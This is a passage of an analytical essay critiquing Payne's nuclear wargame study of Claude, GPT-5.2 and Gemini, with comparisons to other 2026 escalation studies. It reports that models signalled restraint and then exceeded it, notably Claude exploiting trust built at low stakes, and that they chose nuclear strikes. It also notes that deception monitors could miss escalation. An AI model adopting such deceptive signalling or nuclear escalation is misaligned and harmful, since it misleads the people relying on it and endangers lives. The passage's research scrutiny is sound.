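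The models often described each other accurately. Claude called GPT-5.2 a systematic bluffer because its actions were repeatedly milder than its nuclear signals. GPT-5.2 observed that Claude would skip steps on the escalation ladder when that suited it. But some descriptions came from the briefing. GPT-5.2 called Gemini's leader erratic and dangerously tolerant of risk, which almost exactly matches the description of State Beta's leader in State Alpha's intelligence summary. Payne also presents the reasoning about opponents' beliefs as spontaneous, although the models were asked for it in the reflection step.

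Models that described their opponents well still made serious mistakes when GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour near a deadline. In one game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12. It wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat suggested weakening resolve, and it forecast that GPT-5.2 would choose a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 instead chose an action that scores 850 and won outright.

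Gemini made two similar mistakes. On turn 19 of a 20-turn game, it forecast all-out conventional war, which scores 100, but GPT-5.2 chose 725. In another game, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might conceal a real attack, then forecast only a threat, which scores 350, but GPT-5.2 chose 950. In both games, an accident then pushed GPT-5.2's action to 1,000.

These mistakes look more like shallow reasoning than overthinking. Claude and Gemini mostly assumed that GPT-5.2 would stay as restrained as it had been, as an order-0 agent would. They would have forecast differently if they had worked through the decision from GPT-5.2's side, because a side that is behind near the deadline will lose if it holds back, and its opponent has few turns left to retaliate. Half of the 12 games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline, so this situation was common.

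### Deception or poor self-control?

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Matched its signal | Went above it | Stayed below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's honesty varied with the stakes. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time below 200, but went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time between 200 and 500 and 60 per cent of the time above 500. Payne sees this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes are low in order to exploit it when they are high.

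Part of the pattern could arise without a strategy, because selecting turns with unusually aggressive actions also tends to select turns on which the signal was lower than the action. Claude's written reasoning is better evidence of intent. Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), quotes a passage in which Claude forms a second-order belief, that its rivals probably expect more restraint, and reasons that a dramatic escalation would exploit their mistake.

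GPT-5.2 correctly described Claude as repeatedly escalating further than it had signalled, but concluded that Claude either misjudged how others would interpret its choices or could not control its own escalation. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 usually kept to its own signals and did not consider that a rival might exceed its signals on purpose. Its explanation left out Claude's beliefs about GPT-5.2. The right reply depends on the explanation, since reassurance may calm an opponent that is escalating by mistake but encourages one that is exploiting restraint.

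GPT-5.2's explanation was not absurd, because accidents did occur in the simulation, on 46 turns in 18 of the 21 games. The models also made the opposite mistake, treating opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. No model told its opponent that its escalation had been unintended, although the prompt suggested considering it. Saying so might not have helped, because a model that escalated deliberately could also claim it was an accident.

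### A reputation for restraint

Leaving out the games between copies, the models won as follows.

| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible 51 per cent of the time, more often than Claude's or Gemini's. But they trusted it to show restraint, so they escalated without much fear of a response. In one game without a deadline, GPT-5.2 threatened "appropriate measures" but announced only that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude had already chosen a tactical nuclear strike on that turn, and wrote that this was the moment to break its opponent's resolve.

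GPT-5.2's record gave its opponents reason to think it less and less likely to retaliate. In Schelling's terms, it had made its promise of restraint believable but not its threat of retaliation.

Payne suspects that this restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. If so, the training created a high threshold for escalation but did not rule it out. In games with deadlines, GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0 to 75 per cent and its average action from 78 to 200, while the other two models' averages barely changed. On the last turn of the minerals race, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, then chose a tactical strike and won.

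The reversal is probably not just luck. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, there would have been only about a 3 per cent chance of all six coming in games with a deadline. But the games with and without deadlines also differed in opponent and scenario. GPT-5.2 faced Claude in three of its four games without a deadline but only three of its eight with one. Deadlines also came with particular scenarios, including those in which defeat meant annihilation or the overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges that this makes it impossible to isolate the effect of time pressure.

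Some of the paper's examples seem to come from games outside the 21. It describes GPT-5.2 as restrained in the first-strike scenario when no deadline applied, which would be a useful comparison, but Payne's list of games without deadlines does not include that scenario. The paper also quotes turn 18 of a scenario with a 12-turn limit.

Payne also suggests that GPT-5.2 used its reputation for restraint to surprise Gemini on turn 19. But GPT-5.2's signal on that turn was 725, the same as the action it chose, so it announced the attack truthfully, though Gemini could not yet see the message. GPT-5.2's record of restraint could have misled Gemini even if GPT-5.2 had not planned to deceive it.

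### What nuclear threats achieved

Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions (those scoring 125 or more). They did so after 18 per cent of actions at or above the tactical threshold of 450, although an appendix gives 4 out of 28, or 14 per cent. Payne's summary wrongly applies the 25 per cent figure to tactical nuclear use.

Explicit conditional threats did little better, with opponents de-escalating after 27 per cent of 285 threats. GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude made 34. Their success rates were almost the same, at 27 and 29 per cent, even though GPT-5.2 often did not follow through.

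These figures measure how often opponents retreated after threats, but deterrence can succeed without a retreat. An opponent that stays at the same level after a threat may have been about to go higher, and Payne's measure counts that as a failure. In GPT-5.2's game against itself, every nuclear signal that drew neither a strike nor a retreat would have lowered the success rate. Payne also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after conventional actions, so readers can't tell whether nuclear threats made a retreat more or less likely.

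There is better evidence that the models would not make concessions. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or 6.9 per cent of the time.

At least one side reached 450 in 95 per cent of games and 850 in 76 per cent. Payne describes the 95 per cent figure as tactical nuclear use, but it would also count a side that went straight to 850, the threat to strike cities. Payne mentions three cases of strategic threats without earlier nuclear use, so actual strikes may have occurred in slightly fewer than 95 per cent of games.

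Press accounts differ from the paper on this point. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* describes nuclear escalation as unavoidable in nearly every scenario, which is a stronger claim than that it happened. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on turn 4 of the first-strike scenario, and accidents caused the other two.

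### Three games against a copy

Each model played itself only once.

| Model on both sides | Scenario | How credible each side found the other | First nuclear-level action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rising power against a declining one | Highly credible | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | Dispute watched by allies | Highly credible | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | One with a deadline | Not very credible | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

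Payne takes Claude's game as evidence that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. On turn 5, one copy was 3.95 points behind and reasoned that it could not win with conventional forces. On turn 7, it chose 850, a threat against cities, while the other copy chose 350, and it won outright. One copy wrote that they were in an extremely dangerous spiral, but then escalated to 725 because it expected rivals around the world to see backing down as weakness.

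In GPT-5.2's game, high mutual credibility accompanied 40 turns of stalemate. One side slowly lost territory and finished 0.48 points behind, but neither went beyond nuclear signalling. Credibility plausibly had opposite effects in the two models' games because the copies were credible about different things. Claude's copies expected aggression from each other, which gave each a reason to escalate first, as in Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. GPT-5.2's copies expected restraint and did not exploit it. This reading rests on only two games in different scenarios, and a second run of either might have gone differently.

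### Rules that rewarded pressing

The scoring gave the models reasons to escalate. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but only territory decided the winner. In terms of territory, the best reply to an expected escalation was a bigger one, so a more accurate forecast gave a model no reason to hold back. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose 1,000 on the same turn, so one side could attack the other's cities and win. No penalty in these rules matched the heavy loss that both sides suffer from a collision in the standoff, so the two sides had little common interest for deterrence to rely on.

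The territory calculation counted a threat at 850 or 950 as only 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon. This gave a side that wanted the full benefit of a strategic threat a reason to carry out a tactical strike first. The models did not see the scores, but they could see how territory changed after each turn.

The prompts may have pushed the models in the same direction. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. At the decision step, a model that chose an action below the one it forecast for its opponent also had to explain why this was the best strategy, while a model that matched or exceeded its forecast had to explain why it accepted the risk.

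*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make actions more aggressive and could occur only at nuclear levels. This probably affected the counts. A single-step accident turns a nuclear threat at 350 into a nuclear strike, and a side that takes ten nuclear-level actions, each with a 10 per cent risk, has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. But accidents cannot explain the models' own choices of 725, 850 and 950.

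Payne did not run the same games with human players, so nobody knows whether people would have shown more restraint under these rules. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) does compare human participants' choices with those of several models, in a simulated crisis over Taiwan.

### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a small wargame with a different result. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. They tried three versions, with a few runs of each:

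1. The players set their own goals. They avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations.
2. Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.
3. Red received an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. The players then used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may cause escalation, whereas Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame training texts that contain much more about coercion than about de-escalation. The third version supports League and Dawson's explanation, but they stress that a few runs cannot settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and they do not know which difference mattered.

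Payne's results suggest that behaviour depends on both the game and the model. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently across scenarios, and in games without deadlines Claude escalated while GPT-5.2 mostly did not. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had earlier found similar differences between models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas covering nearly 32,000 decisions. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this hurt their results, and Claude was more flexible.

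League and Dawson propose a direct test using one fixed version of a model in one scenario. Over a few hundred runs, researchers would vary whether the players receive goals and whether they choose actions from a menu. If escalation disappeared without assigned goals, that would suggest the results of earlier wargames mainly reflected the games' rules.

None of the newer studies repeats Payne's design, but some also find that framing matters. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7, the least escalatory, escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. One model reached the highest escalation score with few detected lies, so a monitor that looks only for deception could miss dangerous escalation.

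In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested single decisions instead of whole games. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 76 escalation scenarios in which a real country had to decide what to do. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of choosing nuclear threats or use by 4.2 percentage points. The choice of country made a bigger difference, as the average rate across models was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States.

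Part of the gap between under 2 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent arises because the first is a share of choices and the second is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from Payne's rules, the way opponents provoke each other or differences between the models tested.

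Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Payne's games could be at least as variable, because one different choice early on changes what the opponent sees from then on. Six games per pair are too few to measure that variability. Payne ran every game in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes, but Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese.

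Models can be more cautious about nuclear use when they forecast real events than when they play leaders in a simulation. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models assessing a conflict involving Iran considered nuclear threats and other forms of coercion far more likely than actual nuclear use. A model's forecast of what real governments will do may therefore be a poor guide to what it would choose when playing a leader.

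League and Dawson suggest that a state could better predict an adversary's decisions if it knew which AI models the adversary used and for which problems, but Payne's games show that this knowledge could mislead. A state that had studied GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have expected restraint, and might have pressed hardest just as the model, facing a deadline, was about to escalate.
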